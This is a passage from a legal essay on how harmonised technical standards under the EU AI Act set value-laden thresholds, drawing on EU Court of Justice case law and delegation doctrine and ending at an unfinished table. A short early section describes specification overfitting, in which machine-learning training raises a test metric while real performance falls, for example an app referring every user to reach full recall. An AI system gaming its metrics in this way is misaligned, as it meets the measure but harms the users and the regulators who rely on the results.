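With a precise rule, people know how far they can go without breaking it. Kennedy describes the proverbial "bad man" who uses gaps in a rule to commit fraud without punishment. Under a vaguer norm, the same person might be more honest for fear of what a judge would decide.

Defenders of rules have three answers. Vague norms discourage useful conduct as well as harmful conduct. A mild penalty that is nearly certain can deter more than one that may never come. And potential victims can tell from a clear rule when they need to protect themselves, as when buyers inspect goods carefully because they know the law will not help them later. The first two answers apply to AI as much as to anything else, but the third has little force for high-risk AI, because a job applicant, for example, usually cannot inspect the employer's recruitment tool.

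A developer using machine learning can miss a rule's aim without trying to exploit the rule, because training automatically adjusts a system to improve whatever the developer measures. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes a requirement, such as fairness or robustness, from the metric or test dataset that represents it. Nobody can observe fairness directly, so each fairness metric depends on assumptions about which observable facts indicate it. Specification overfitting occurs when a system improves on such a metric but performs worse on its main task or other requirements.

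For example, if the only clause for the melanoma app is a minimum recall, the app can reach 100% by referring everyone to a dermatologist. Of the 10,000 users in the earlier example, 20 had melanoma, so the app would refer 9,980 people without melanoma. The committee could prevent this with a second clause that limits false alarms, but it would then be deciding how many needless referrals are acceptable for each cancer found, which is another value choice.

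The study examined how researchers deal with the problem in 74 papers, published between 2018 and mid-2023, that measured an additional requirement besides performance on the main task. In 62 of them, researchers also tried to improve the system on that measure, and in 48 they studied the effect on other measures. But 59 gave no advice on how developers should use the results, and only one made a concrete recommendation for getting a better system overall. These figures don't show how often systems got worse, but they suggest that a committee looking for tested advice on combining several thresholds would have found very little in the literature by mid-2023.

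The AI Act does not make a metric the sole proof of compliance, and the general wording of its requirements still applies to a system that has passed every test in a standard. The study therefore goes too far when it also says the Act assumes that every requirement has accurate metrics and that changing a system to pass a test won't harm its overall performance.

EU law combines the two forms. The cited standard can serve as a rule, while the essential requirement behind it remains an open-ended norm. The standard is voluntary, so a provider whose good system fails an ill-fitting test can prove compliance in another way, which reduces over-inclusion. Authorities can also rebut the presumption of conformity and act against a harmful system that passes, which reduces under-inclusion. In theory, this combination is better than either form alone, but it works only if authorities look beyond the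 test results. They have the least reason to do so when a system has met a clear numerical threshold in the standard.

### Clear tests without interpreting the law

The European Commission assesses draft standards with a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. It used the checklist for its February 2025 review and planned to use it again for the final assessments. Its reply to the Ombudsman summarises several of the criteria. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests should be reproducible and demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. It should also avoid interpreting legal requirements or repeating them unsuitably.

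These demands are largely compatible for most product standards, but they conflict when the law requires an "appropriate level of accuracy". The table applies three of these demands to four invented clauses for a melanoma app.

| Clause | No room for arbitrary choices? | Objectively verifiable? | Avoids interpreting "appropriate"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall must be appropriate to the app's use | No | No | Yes, but it only repeats the law |
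| Recall must be at least 95% | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| The provider must set a minimum recall and give reasons, and the app must reach it | Doubtful | Only against the provider's own figure | Yes |
| The provider must measure recall separately for each skin type, by a set method | Yes, about the method | Yes, for the measurement | Yes, because it leaves the level open |

The 95% clause is what an engineer would expect the first two criteria to produce. It offers only one sufficient way to comply, so an app with a recall of 94% might still be lawful. But the clause still interprets the law, because a provider that follows it gains a presumption that 95% is enough, and "enough" is what the law means by "appropriate". A standard for the walls of a pressure vessel interprets "safe" in the same sense. If the checklist ruled out this kind of interpretation, it would rule out most harmonised standards,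 so the criterion against interpretation is probably aimed at drafters who paraphrase or redefine the legal text. On that reading, the 95% clause passes, and the standards body decides how many missed cancers are tolerable.

Whether the third clause passes depends on the word "arbitrary". Kennedy uses it to mean the hidden use of improper criteria. By that definition, a provider that sets its own threshold and records sound reasons is not arbitrary, even if another provider would choose differently. If "no room for arbitrary choices" means that two competent people must always get the same result, the clause fails. The clause also comes close to regulating the company instead of the product. The Commission evidently does not apply that distinction rigidly, since in October 2026 it cited EN 18286, which is entirely about how a provider organises its work.

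The last clause satisfies all three criteria only because it is limited to the method of measurement and leaves the level of recall to the Act. The standard's Annex Z would have to make this clear so that the presumption of conformity did not extend to the level of recall.

A standard for a value-laden requirement can therefore fully meet both demands only if choosing a threshold does not count as interpreting the law. If it does count, the standard can meet them only for the measurable part of the requirement and must leave the rest open. The checklist doesn't settle this question, so the Commission has to decide it when it assesses a draft. Its decision will determine whether the standards body, the provider or the authorities make the value choice.

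Drafters might also try to pass the checklist by changing the meaning of a word. Kennedy notes that lawyers disagree about which terms are factual enough to support a rule, and that their views change over time. Some antitrust scholars thought "competition" could give precise answers, while others found it hopelessly vague. Similarly, a statistician can use "bias" to mean a measurable, objectively verifiable difference, but for a discrimination lawyer that difference may be only the start of the inquiry. A clause that used the statistical meaning would be easy to test but might not answer the legal question.

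### Rules that a machine adapts to each case

The legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett claim that machines can remove the need to choose between precise rules and open-ended norms by tailoring a rule to each case. In Diver's example, a computer makes the third option practical. Tables with dozens of variables are hard for a pilot or an official to use, but software can instantly look up the right entry and show the pilot whether he may fly that day.

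For the melanoma app, a tailored rule could replace a single referral threshold with a decision for each patient. Let p be the probability that the patient has melanoma, and let U again be the weight of one missed melanoma, counted in needless referrals. The expected harm is p × U if the patient is not referred and 1 − p if the patient is. The app should refer the patient when p × U > 1 − p, or equivalently when p > 1 ÷ (1 + U).

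If U is 100, the app refers everyone whose risk is above about 1%. If U is 20, it refers only those above about 4.8%, so a patient with a 2% risk would see a dermatologist only in the first case. Better data improve only the estimate of p, the patient's risk. Somebody still has to choose the goal, and in a tailored system that choice affects every patient but is harder to notice than a threshold printed in a standard.

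Much of the claim still holds despite this reply. Where people agree on the goal, tailoring could greatly reduce over-inclusion and under-inclusion. It could also make disagreement easier to handle if legislators had to state U openly and could see how many patients each value would affect. But tailoring cannot create agreement on a requirement that legislators left open because they disagreed.

A language model might instead apply an open-ended norm directly, judging from a system's file whether its accuracy is "appropriate". If this cut the cost of each application of the norm from €1,100 to €200, then in Kaplow's comparison an error-free rule would need 9,000 applications to pay for itself instead of 900, so there would be less reason to write thresholds. The model's judgments would still need testing, and Diver's distinction between transparency and congruence applies here too. A thousand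 copies of one model may agree almost perfectly because they share the same training, but their agreement is not evidence that their judgments give a missed cancer the weight the legislature would.

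## The legal status of technical standards in the Court of Justice's case law

The weight of a threshold in a cited standard depends on how courts and authorities treat it. Since 2012 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has considered the status of private technical standards in a series of cases, none of them about AI. In most of them, a national court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret a piece of EU law, or whether it was valid, and then decided the dispute itself in light of the answer.

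### A private certifier with public power

Fra.bo, an Italian company, made copper fittings that connect water or gas pipes. The DVGW, a private German association, certified one of them in 2000 and later added a test in which the rubber seal had to withstand water at 110°C for 3,000 hours. In 2005 it cancelled the certificate because Fra.bo had not submitted a report showing that the fitting passed. EU law forbids member states to obstruct imports from one another, and in case C-171/11 a German court asked whether this prohibition could also apply to a private body.

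In Fra.bo (2012), the Court of Justice held that the rules on free movement of goods can apply to a private standards body, in this case the DVGW. German law treated certified fittings as compliant, only the DVGW could certify them, and almost all German customers bought only certified ones. A manufacturer could rely on an expert's report instead, but this was of little practical use. The DVGW therefore controlled entry to the German market, whatever its legal form. The Court did not decide whether the DVGW's 3,000-hour test was justified.

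The judges considered whether sellers had a realistic alternative to certification, even though certification was formally voluntary. AI providers have a formal alternative to following the cited standards, since they can document their own solutions. If hospitals and employers refuse to buy systems that don't follow those standards, that alternative may be as little use to providers as the expert report was to Fra.bo. But CEN and CENELEC write standards and do not certify products, so the case does not settle whether free-movement law binds them too.

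### Cracked floors in Dublin

James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin on a 225 mm layer of crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked, nobody could use the building, and the builder spent €1.5 million on repairs. In 2011 the Irish High Court found that pyrite, a mineral containing sulphur, had caused the damage. Tests on rock dug out of the building showed that it did not meet the Irish version of a harmonised standard, EN 13242, particularly on sulphur. This meant Irish Asphalt had broken its contract, because Irish sales law requires goods to be of "merchantable quality" and fit for their purpose.

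The supplier appealed, and the Irish Supreme Court referred several questions to the Court of Justice, which answered them in *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016). The Court first held that it could interpret a privately written standard, because a cited harmonised standard "forms part of EU law". The law presumes that a product meeting the standard satisfies the essential requirements, so the text of the standard determines whether the manufacturer benefits from that presumption. The judges considered that the standard had legal effects even though manufacturers could prove compliance in other ways.

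The standard's private origin did not change this conclusion either, because the Commission had initiated, managed and monitored the work. The judges noted that the Commission's request specified which products and characteristics the standard had to cover. CEN also had to submit a work programme, progress reports and final drafts.

The Commission supervises the AI standards in similar steps, but its instructions on matters such as human oversight and accuracy are much less precise. Even in the Irish case, the Commission did not control everything, because EN 13242 took its method for measuring sulphur from another standard, EN 1744-1, which CEN had adopted without a request from the Commission.

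The Irish court also asked whether it had to rely on the standard's test method, applied at the time of supply, and whether it had to presume that rock made to the standard was fit for purpose. The Court of Justice answered no to both. The directive on construction products harmonised only access to the market. The presumption therefore allows a product to circulate freely in the EU, but does not determine whether a seller has kept a contract. The Irish court could rely on later tests and on Irish sales law.

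Because the presumption did not apply to the contract, the Court did not answer the follow-up question of whether a party can rebut it only with the standard's own tests. It also left open whether it could declare a standard invalid, and it did not discuss the Meroni doctrine, its limits on handing public powers to outside bodies, which its Advocate General had addressed. (An Advocate General is an independent adviser who proposes a solution before the judges decide.)

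A year later, in Anstar (C-630/16), the Court used its new power to interpret a standard. A Finnish manufacturer and the national product-safety agency disagreed over the CE marking of steel parts that builders fix in concrete before it sets. The dispute depended on whether EN 1090-1, a harmonised standard for structural steel and aluminium components, covered these parts. The Court held that it did if they had a structural function, meaning that removing them would immediately reduce the strength of the building. The case did not concern the standard's validity.

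Anstar is relevant to vague words in AI standards. If JTC 21 requires providers to correct "significant" differences in error rates, a company and an authority may disagree about what is significant. The Court of Justice, not the committee, would make the final decision. A committee that avoids a value choice by writing vaguely may therefore leave part of that choice to judges.

### How a test method changed the limit for tar

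In the cigarette case, the EU legislature set the limits itself. Directive 2014/40 allows each cigarette to emit at most 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide. It also requires laboratories to measure these emissions using methods from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

Under the ISO method, a machine takes a 35 ml puff once a minute. The machine leaves open the tiny filter holes that let in air and dilute the smoke, but smokers cover many of them with their lips and fingers. A rival method, Canadian Intense, blocks the holes and takes a 55 ml puff every 30 seconds. The Dutch public health institute RIVM tested cigarettes this way and in 2018 and 2023 found emissions about three times as high on average as under the ISO method, according to the campaign site TabakNee in *Advocate General of the EU Court* (2025). The table applies this average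 to an invented cigarette exactly at the legal limits under the ISO method.

| Substance | ISO method (equal to the legal limit) | Intensive method, at three times the ISO result |
|---|---|---|
| Tar | 10 mg | about 30 mg |
| Nicotine | 1 mg | about 3 mg |
| Carbon monoxide | 10 mg | about 30 mg |

The ratio differs between brands. DutchNews.nl (2022) reported tar at up to 26 times the "official norm", which presumably means 26 times the ISO result for a very light cigarette, since 26 times the legal limit would be 260 mg. No machine copies every smoker, so the intensive method does not give a single true figure either. But if emissions were really three times the ISO results, most cigarettes on sale would exceed the limits.

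In 2018 a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking and 14 other applicants asked the national product-safety authority to take filter cigarettes off the market. The authority refused, and a court in Rotterdam asked the Court of Justice whether the EU tobacco directive's reference to ISO standards was valid. In case C-160/20, the Court upheld the reference, reasoning that the legislature has broad discretion in political, economic and social choices and may refer to technical standards (press release *Filter cigarettes*, 2022). The tobacco industry's part in writing the standards did not make the reference invalid. Studies published after the directive's adoption in April 2014 could not invalidate the reference either, because the Court assesses validity by what was known at that time.

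The Court held that the ISO standards could not bind the public generally, because the EU had never published them in its Official Journal. The standards did bind companies that could obtain the official text through national standards bodies. Where the ISO method did not bind someone, any method used instead had to be suitable for measuring what a cigarette releases when smoked as intended, and had to start from a high level of health protection.

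In November 2022 the Rotterdam court ruled for the foundation. It found that the ISO method did not bind the foundation. It also found that the method did not comply with the directive, because it took too little account of the holes that smokers cover. DutchNews.nl (2022) reported that the court declined to approve RIVM's method and said the Commission had to provide an alternative. The authority had to decide again on the foundation's request. On appeal, a higher Dutch court, the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, sent the dispute back to the Court of Justice.

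That second reference led to *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026), decided on 21 April 2026 as case C-155/24. The foundation lost on the main point. It had been able to read the official ISO text, so it could not insist on another method merely because the text was missing from the Official Journal. The Court did not find that the ISO method measures what smokers inhale. Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou had suggested reopening the hearing to examine whether a law that relies on an unpublished standard is valid, according to *The CJEU questioned on the validity of cigarette emission measurements* (2025) from France's National Committee Against Smoking. The judges left the provision in force. The case then returned to the Dutch tribunal for a final judgment, and TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026) presents a revision of the directive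 as the way to change the method.

The case suggests that legislators do not fully control a limit if engineers choose how to measure it. The legislature set the limit at 10 mg of tar, but the effective limit depended on whether the laboratory covered the holes in the filter. Suppose legislators set a minimum recall of 95% for melanoma apps and left the test to JTC 21. An app might reach 95% on a dermatologist's well-lit images but only 80% on patients' own phone photos. To keep control of the decision, legislators would also have to state what the test must represent, such as how the app performs when its users take the photos.

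The AI Act avoids one cause of the cigarette dispute. The tobacco directive made the ISO method compulsory, so the foundation could not use better measurements to enforce the limits. Harmonised standards under the AI Act are voluntary, and an authority can test a system differently. But the Act has no equivalent of the numerical tar limits, which gave the foundation something to compare its measurements with.

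### Who may read the standards

Most people had to pay to read harmonised standards. In 2018 two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four of them, mostly on the safety of toys. The Commission refused in order to protect CEN's copyright, and in 2021 the General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld the refusal.

The Court of Justice overturned both decisions on 5 March 2024 in case C-588/21 P. According to its press release, *The European harmonised technical standards on the safety of toys* (2024), there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because their legal effects make them part of EU law. In the judgment, the Court also referred back to Fra.bo and observed that companies can find it difficult or even impossible to prove compliance in other ways, such as through an individual expert report, because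 of the administrative burden and cost. This supports the second premise of the argument against delegation, that whoever writes a measurable clause makes the value choice for those who follow it.

The ruling did not end copyright in standards. The judges did not follow Advocate General Laila Medina's proposal to exclude harmonised standards from copyright protection in general, a decision CEN and CENELEC welcomed in *Copyright protection of harmonized standards not in question* (2024). But the applicants' lawyers said the outcome would require "a full reset" of European standardisation, according to Euronews (2024). The ruling leaves open how the standards bodies will replace lost sales if people can get the texts for free.

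By the same reasoning, people in the EU can ask the Commission for EN 18286, the first AI standard it cited. The ruling does not give them access to the drafts of the other AI standards, in which the committee is still making its choices. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked for openness at that stage.

ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, are trying to limit the effects of the 2024 judgment. In September 2024 the Commission granted access to some of their international standards, and in December they asked the General Court to annul that decision. According to the court's notice of case T-631/24, *International Electrotechnical Commission and ISO v Commission* (2025), they argue that the judgment covered only European harmonised standards, and that the Commission should have assessed the public interest separately and consulted them first. They also complain that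 the Commission took their intellectual property without fair compensation and disclosed the documents to people anywhere in the world, including those not subject to EU law. The case still appears to be pending.

The second cigarette judgment has since weakened part of this claim. The Court's *Monthly Case Law Digest April 2026* (2026) explains that access to ISO standards that EU law makes mandatory must be general, effective, free of charge and non-discriminatory. The public interest in reading them prevails over ISO's intellectual property, and the EU must pay for access. CEN and CENELEC (2026) pointed out that the Court had again not ruled on whether copyright exists in standards.

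ISO and the IEC still have an argument to make about documents that EU law does not make mandatory. A cited AI standard could take a definition or a test method from an ISO document, as EN 13242 took its sulphur test from EN 1744-1. Someone rejected by a recruitment tool might then obtain the cited standard but not the ISO document that explains how the provider measured bias.

### How far "part of EU law" reaches

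Scholars and lawyers disagree about what follows from the words in James Elliott. On a broad reading, the public should be able to read a cited standard freely, nobody should own it, and courts should be able to review its validity, as with other EU law. Advocate General Medina took this approach to access, reasoning, as IEU Monitoring reported, that harmonised standards belong to EU law, so nobody should have to pay to read them. The academic article *Is it really all about the money* places James Elliott, the 2022 cigarette case and Public.Resource.Org in one line of judgments that brings standards into the public domain.

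Dingemann and Kottmann (2020), in *Legal Opinion On the European System of Harmonised Standards*, read the phrase narrowly, as relating "solely" to whether the Court of Justice may answer a national court's questions. They are practising lawyers who wrote for the German economics ministry when the Commission was checking standards more closely and, in their view, making the process less efficient. They argue that if judges treated harmonised standards like all other EU law, the New Approach itself would be in doubt, because that approach relies on private bodies writing voluntary texts outside the legislative process.

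The word "solely" is no longer accurate, because the Court has since used the phrase for another purpose. In 2024 it relied on the status of the toy standards to allow the public access to them. But the narrow reading has not failed completely, because the Court has not drawn several consequences that the broad reading would imply.

| Possible consequence for a cited standard | Position in December 2026 |
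|---|---|
| The Court of Justice may interpret it | Decided in James Elliott and applied in Anstar |
| A member state may not add requirements for market access | Stated in James Elliott for construction products |
| The public may read it free of charge | Decided for the toy standards in 2024 |
| It must appear in full in the Official Journal | The cigarette cases concerned compulsory ISO methods, not voluntary standards |
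| It loses copyright protection | Not decided |
| The Court of Justice may declare its content invalid | Not decided |
| The EU must pay for damage caused by an error in it | Not decided; Dingemann and Kottmann say no |

The fourth row needs care because writers often discuss standards named in legislation together with those that the Commission cites. A comment on Verfassungsblog (2024), for example, uses one name for both for simplicity. The difference affects whether a standard is binding. The ISO method for tar is compulsory, but a provider can ignore EN 18286 and still comply with the law.

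In its 2024 judgment, the Court derived the status of standards from their legal effects, which suggests how the disagreement may develop. This reasoning explains the ruling on access, since people need to be able to read a text that affects their legal position. They also need some way to contest it, so judicial review of a standard's content would be a natural next step. The reasoning gives less support for ending copyright in standards, because the EU can pay for access and leave the rights in place.

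Dingemann and Kottmann also argue that before citing a standard, the Commission must compare it with its request and with the legislation, looking mainly at formal aspects, completeness and logical consistency. In their view, it may not replace the content that the standards bodies agreed on. If they are right, the Commission could probably refuse an AI standard that left out a required subject, but would find it hard to refuse one on the ground that its threshold tolerated too many wrongful rejections. Its approval would then do little to answer the objection that standards bodies lack the authority to make such choices. In James Elliott, the Court relied on the Commission's control when it explained the legal status of EN 13242, but did not say how thorough that control must be.

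### What a conforming provider can still lose

The wording of the AI Act indirectly confirms that an authority can rebut the presumption of conformity. Under Article 79, a national authority that finds a system non-compliant must tell the Commission and the other member states why, and one of the listed reasons is a shortcoming in the harmonised standard. That reason would make little sense if following a standard always proved compliance.

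The Act does not specify what evidence an authority needs. Since James Elliott left this point open, a provider might argue that only the standard's own test counts as evidence. That would make the presumption almost impossible to rebut when the test itself is the problem, as it was with the filter holes. Article 79's reference to shortcomings is a good argument against this restriction.

Suppose that, under a cited standard, providers of recruitment tools compare error rates by sex and, separately, by age. A tool passes both tests but wrongly rejects a large share of women over 50. An authority can act in two ways.

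The authority can conclude that the tool does not comply with the Act's general requirements, despite the test results. It can then order the provider to correct or withdraw the tool, and the provider may face a fine. If the Commission or another member state objects to the measure, the Commission decides whether it was justified. If the Commission agrees with the authority and attributes the problem to the standard, Article 81 requires it to start the procedure for objecting to the standard.

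The authority can instead accept that the tool complies and rely on Article 82, which covers compliant high-risk systems that still present a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. The authority must first evaluate the system and consult the national body that protects the fundamental rights concerned. If it finds such a risk, it must require the provider or another responsible company to remove the risk within a set period. The correction must cover all affected systems the company has supplied in the EU. The authority informs the Commission and the other member states, and the Commission decides whether the measure was justified. For AI in regulated products, equivalent procedures in product law take precedence.

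Article 82 matters to the argument against delegation because it means a standards body never has the final say on what is safe enough. An authority can require corrections even to a system that meets every clause of the standard and every essential requirement. But to do so, the authority has to make the value choice that the standard seemed to have settled. The Act borrows its definition of a product presenting a risk from the EU's general market surveillance law, under which the possible harm must go beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable" for the product's intended purpose. The authority therefore needs its own view of what is acceptable, and must defend it against a company that fully complied with the standard.

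Article 82 also works only after somebody has noticed the problem. Most providers of stand-alone systems assess their own compliance, and a rejected applicant rarely learns how other applicants fared. A provider that follows the Act has broken no rule, so it risks an order under Article 82 rather than a fine, and has less reason to be cautious. The article's practical value will become clear only from enforcement, including how many conforming systems authorities examine each year and how often the Commission supports those authorities.

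Courts that hear private disputes have more freedom. James Elliott suggests that a judge hearing a hospital's breach of contract claim against the supplier of a faulty AI system need not presume that a conforming system was fit for its purpose. Article 40 of the AI Act presumes conformity only with requirements of the Act and does not mention contracts. A provider therefore probably couldn't distinguish James Elliott by arguing that the directive on construction products was only about trade, whereas the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. Conformity alone would not defeat a discrimination claim either, because such a claim rests on other legislation, which the presumption does not cover.

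### Challenging the standard itself

Under Article 11 of *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard it considers inadequate. The Commission then consults a committee of national representatives and decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Withdrawal removes the presumption of conformity, but the standard remains a private document that companies can buy and use.

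Germany objected to several standards for construction products, including sports floors and storage tanks, because it thought they dealt inadequately with health and safety. The Commission kept the standards' citations in the Official Journal, Germany sued, and the Court of Justice dismissed its final appeals in December 2020 (joined cases C-475/19 P and C-688/19 P). The dispute still shows that states can challenge such a decision in court.

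Dingemann and Kottmann conclude that member states may also ask the EU courts to annul the original decision to cite a standard, and may sue if the Commission rejects a standard or fails to act. The time limit is two months, plus a few weeks for publication and distance. For EN 18286, cited on 14 October 2026, it should expire in early January 2027.

Private parties face greater obstacles. They must show that the citation directly concerns them, which is hard for a job applicant who may never learn that an employer's software follows the standard. They can instead dispute the citation's validity in a national court, which may refer the question to the Court of Justice, but they first need a case in which the standard matters. Even then, the judges might examine only whether the Commission's decision was lawful, not the committee's threshold.

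Challenging a citation with new evidence may also be difficult. In the 2022 cigarette judgment, the Court refused to assess the directive's validity on the basis of later studies. If it treats citations the same way, researchers who discover in 2029 that an AI test misses a serious form of bias could not use that discovery to show that a 2027 citation was invalid from the start. They would have to persuade a government or the European Parliament to object, or an authority to act against particular systems.

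On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law to replace Regulation 1025/2012. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), Ola Adach of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technologies, lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards among the problems behind the revision. The Commission also wants to cut the average time to produce a standard from six years to four and let other standards organisations contribute, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Until Parliament and Council adopt a replacement, the existing objection procedure continues to apply to the AI standards.

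## How far EU law allows law-making power to be delegated

The Court of Justice has never decided whether standards bodies may make the value choices in a law such as the AI Act. The closest precedents concern other bodies that EU institutions gave tasks to, including a scrap-metal fund, a committee on pensions and a financial regulator. These rulings, the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights each provide a test that lawyers could apply to a technical standard.

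### From scrap metal to short selling

In the 1950s imported scrap cost Europe's steelmakers more than local scrap, so they paid levies into a fund that evened out the price. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of today's Commission, let two private-law bodies in Brussels run this system. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged a bill based on their figures, and in 1958 the Court annulled the High Authority's decision (case 9/56).

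The High Authority had let the two bodies use its powers without the duties that came with them, such as giving reasons. It had also given them too much freedom, because they had to reconcile the treaty's several goals, including low prices and a steady supply, and doing so meant making economic policy. Under the resulting Meroni doctrine, an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if a court can strictly review their use against objective criteria that the institution has set. It may not delegate wide discretion, because responsibility for the policy would then pass to the other body.

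The test for a technical standard is whether a judge could tell from criteria in the legislation that the drafters had done their task correctly. For example, a judge could check a log format against the purposes of logging listed in Article 12 of the AI Act. But the Act's only criterion for checking a minimum recall of 95% for melanoma apps is the word "appropriate".

Romano (98/80, 1981) concerned the exchange rate that a Belgian insurance institute used to convert a man's Italian pension. The institute had followed a decision of the Administrative Commission, a body of government representatives that helped member states apply European social security rules. The Court held that the Council could not empower this body to adopt acts with the force of law. Its decisions could help the authorities but could not oblige them to use a particular method or interpretation. For standards, Romano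 raises the question of whether courts and authorities must follow them. They need not follow a harmonised standard as the Belgian institute followed the exchange rate, because they can rebut the presumption of conformity, but they must accept that presumption until they rebut it.

The Court relaxed both precedents in 2014, in case C-270/12. EU legislators had allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to ban short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less) in emergencies. The United Kingdom argued that this gave an agency too much discretion, but the Court disagreed. ESMA could act only if a threat to financial markets or stability had cross-border effects and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult other bodies, and its measures were temporary. The Court also noted that the treaties now expressly provide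 for judicial review of EU agencies' acts, including those that apply to everyone.

ESMA therefore had some discretion, but within conditions that a court could check. The ruling allows more discretion than Meroni did, which would help an EU agency that wrote AI standards but helps CEN and CENELEC much less. The Court distinguished ESMA from the bodies in Meroni partly because EU legislators had created ESMA, while those bodies were private. CEN and CENELEC are private associations under Belgian law, as those bodies were.

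### Choices that belong in legislation

Two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU let legislators delegate rule-making to the Commission. Under Article 290, the Commission may be allowed to adopt delegated acts, which supplement or amend "non-essential elements" of a law. Legislators must define the aims, content, scope and duration of this power. If the law allows it, Parliament or the Council can revoke the power or veto an act. Under Article 291, the Commission may adopt implementing acts to ensure that everyone applies a law in the same way. Committees of member state representatives supervise these acts, and Parliament has no veto. Neither article mentions private bodies. In the short-selling case, the Court accepted that legislators may also give powers to an EU agency outside these two articles, but it did not extend this to private associations.

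The essential elements of a law must stay in the legislation. The Court explained what counts as essential in *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10, 2012). The Council had adopted rules for sea patrols coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency, as a supplement to the existing border code rather than as new legislation. The rules allowed border guards to stop, board and search ships, detain the people on board and take them to another country. The Court annulled the rules but left them in effect until legislators replaced them.

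The judges found that such powers require political choices because they involve weighing conflicting interests. The powers also interfered with the fundamental rights of the people on board so much that the legislature had to be involved. Legislators cannot make an element non-essential simply by labelling it so, because the Court reviews that classification against objective factors.

A technical setting can involve a similar choice. In an invented example, cameras at passport control compare a million travellers a year with a watchlist, and 200 of the travellers are actually on it. The provider can choose between two settings.

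| | Sensitive setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among innocent travellers | 0.1%, or about 1,000 people | 0.01%, or about 100 people |
| Wanted people missed | 2%, or 4 people | 6%, or 12 people |

With the cautious setting, border guards stop about 900 fewer innocent people but let eight more wanted people through. A standard that capped false alarms at 0.01% would require this trade-off. The guards' legal powers would stay the same, an important difference from the Frontex case, but the standard would affect how often they used those powers on innocent people.

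Such a cap might still count as a detail, because legislators have already decided that these systems are lawful under certain conditions, and every implementing act involves some weighing of interests. The Court has not said how small a political choice must be before legislators may delegate it. The argument against delegation based on C-355/10 is therefore strongest where a clause would determine how seriously a system may interfere with people's rights, and weak where it would only distribute costs between companies.

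### Limits on rights must be "provided for by law"

Article 52(1) of the Charter also requires any limit on a fundamental right to be provided for by law, respect the essence of the right and be proportionate. The Court has held that the law permitting an interference must itself define the scope of that interference. An AI requirement satisfies this rule if a person could learn from legislation, without consulting a committee's standard, how far a system may interfere with a right.

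Legislators can still use general wording. Poland challenged a copyright rule that in practice makes large platforms, such as YouTube, filter what users upload. In 2022 the Court upheld the rule in case C-401/19, although legislators had let the platforms choose their filtering methods. It accepted that a limit on a right may be worded openly enough to keep up with changing circumstances. But the judges relied on the directive's firm requirement that, whatever method platforms chose, filtering must not block lawful uploads.

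Parts of the AI Act have a similar structure. Article 10 refers to discrimination that EU law prohibits, so other legislation and its case law set an outer limit. But legislators set no such limit for the "acceptable" risk that may remain under Article 9.

Defenders of standardisation can object that a standard does not limit anyone's rights and only gives a provider a presumption of conformity when it sells a system. The employer or police force that later uses the system needs its own legal basis, and the Charter binds EU institutions and member states much more directly than it binds companies. This objection is persuasive for a private recruitment tool, where other laws govern the employer's decision, but weaker when a public authority uses the system. If police rely on a tool because it meets a cited accuracy threshold, that threshold may in practice determine how many innocent people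 they investigate, even though the law authorising its use contains no figure.

### Whether harmonised standards are a delegation

All these tests assume that law-making power has been delegated. In his 2016 opinion in James Elliott, Advocate General Manuel Campos Sánchez-Bordona described the drafting of harmonised standards as a "controlled" legislative delegation to a private body, because the Commission requests the standards and publishes their references, and public authorities can object to them. The practical effects of standards support his view, since the Court has acknowledged that companies can find it hard to prove compliance in any other way.

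The judges in James Elliott instead described the standard as a measure that implements the directive and is strictly governed by its essential requirements. This fits a standard for crushed rock, where the Commission's request had specified the characteristics to be covered. It fits less well where the essential requirement is a single adjective, because a word like "appropriate" cannot strictly determine which number the standard should set.

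The case against calling this a delegation is that providers may ignore a standard, that the Commission assesses each one and decides whether to cite it, and that the Commission gives away none of its own power. In Meroni, by contrast, the High Authority had handed over powers that the treaty gave to it. In *Konsultation der Europäischen Kommission zur Überarbeitung der Verordnung (EU) Nr. 1025/2012* (2025), KAN, a German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, defends the related principle of clearly separating legislative responsibility from technical standardisation, which it considers a reliable principle of the existing system.

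The last of these points is weaker under the AI Act than under older product laws. Article 41 allows the Commission to write common specifications, but only if standardisation fails. And even if the Commission delegates nothing, Parliament and Council may have done so in Article 40, which attaches a legal effect to texts that private bodies have yet to write.

If the Commission checks only whether a draft is complete and consistent, as Dingemann and Kottmann think it must, the standards body makes the value choice and Meroni is relevant. If the Commission examines a threshold and adopts it as its own, the decision becomes an act of a public institution. That answers much of the objection based on Meroni, but under Articles 290 and 291 the Commission may not settle essential elements either. So if a choice belongs to the legislature, closer supervision by the Commission can't make it delegable.

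The better defence is that standards are voluntary, but this protects only providers, who can decline to follow them. A job applicant or a traveller cannot opt out of a threshold the provider has chosen to follow.

A challenge to the whole system of harmonised standards would probably fail. The Court has interpreted these standards and ordered access to them without suggesting that the arrangement is unlawful, and it has repeatedly stressed the Commission's control. A challenge to the citation of one clause would be more likely to succeed, especially if the clause set how much interference with a right is tolerable.

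### Which requirements are most exposed

The next table applies the tests to measurable clauses that JTC 21 might write. The ratings are a legal assessment, since no court has ruled on these clauses.

| What the clause would settle | Could a judge check it against criteria in legislation? | Would it settle a conflict of interests or limit rights? | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
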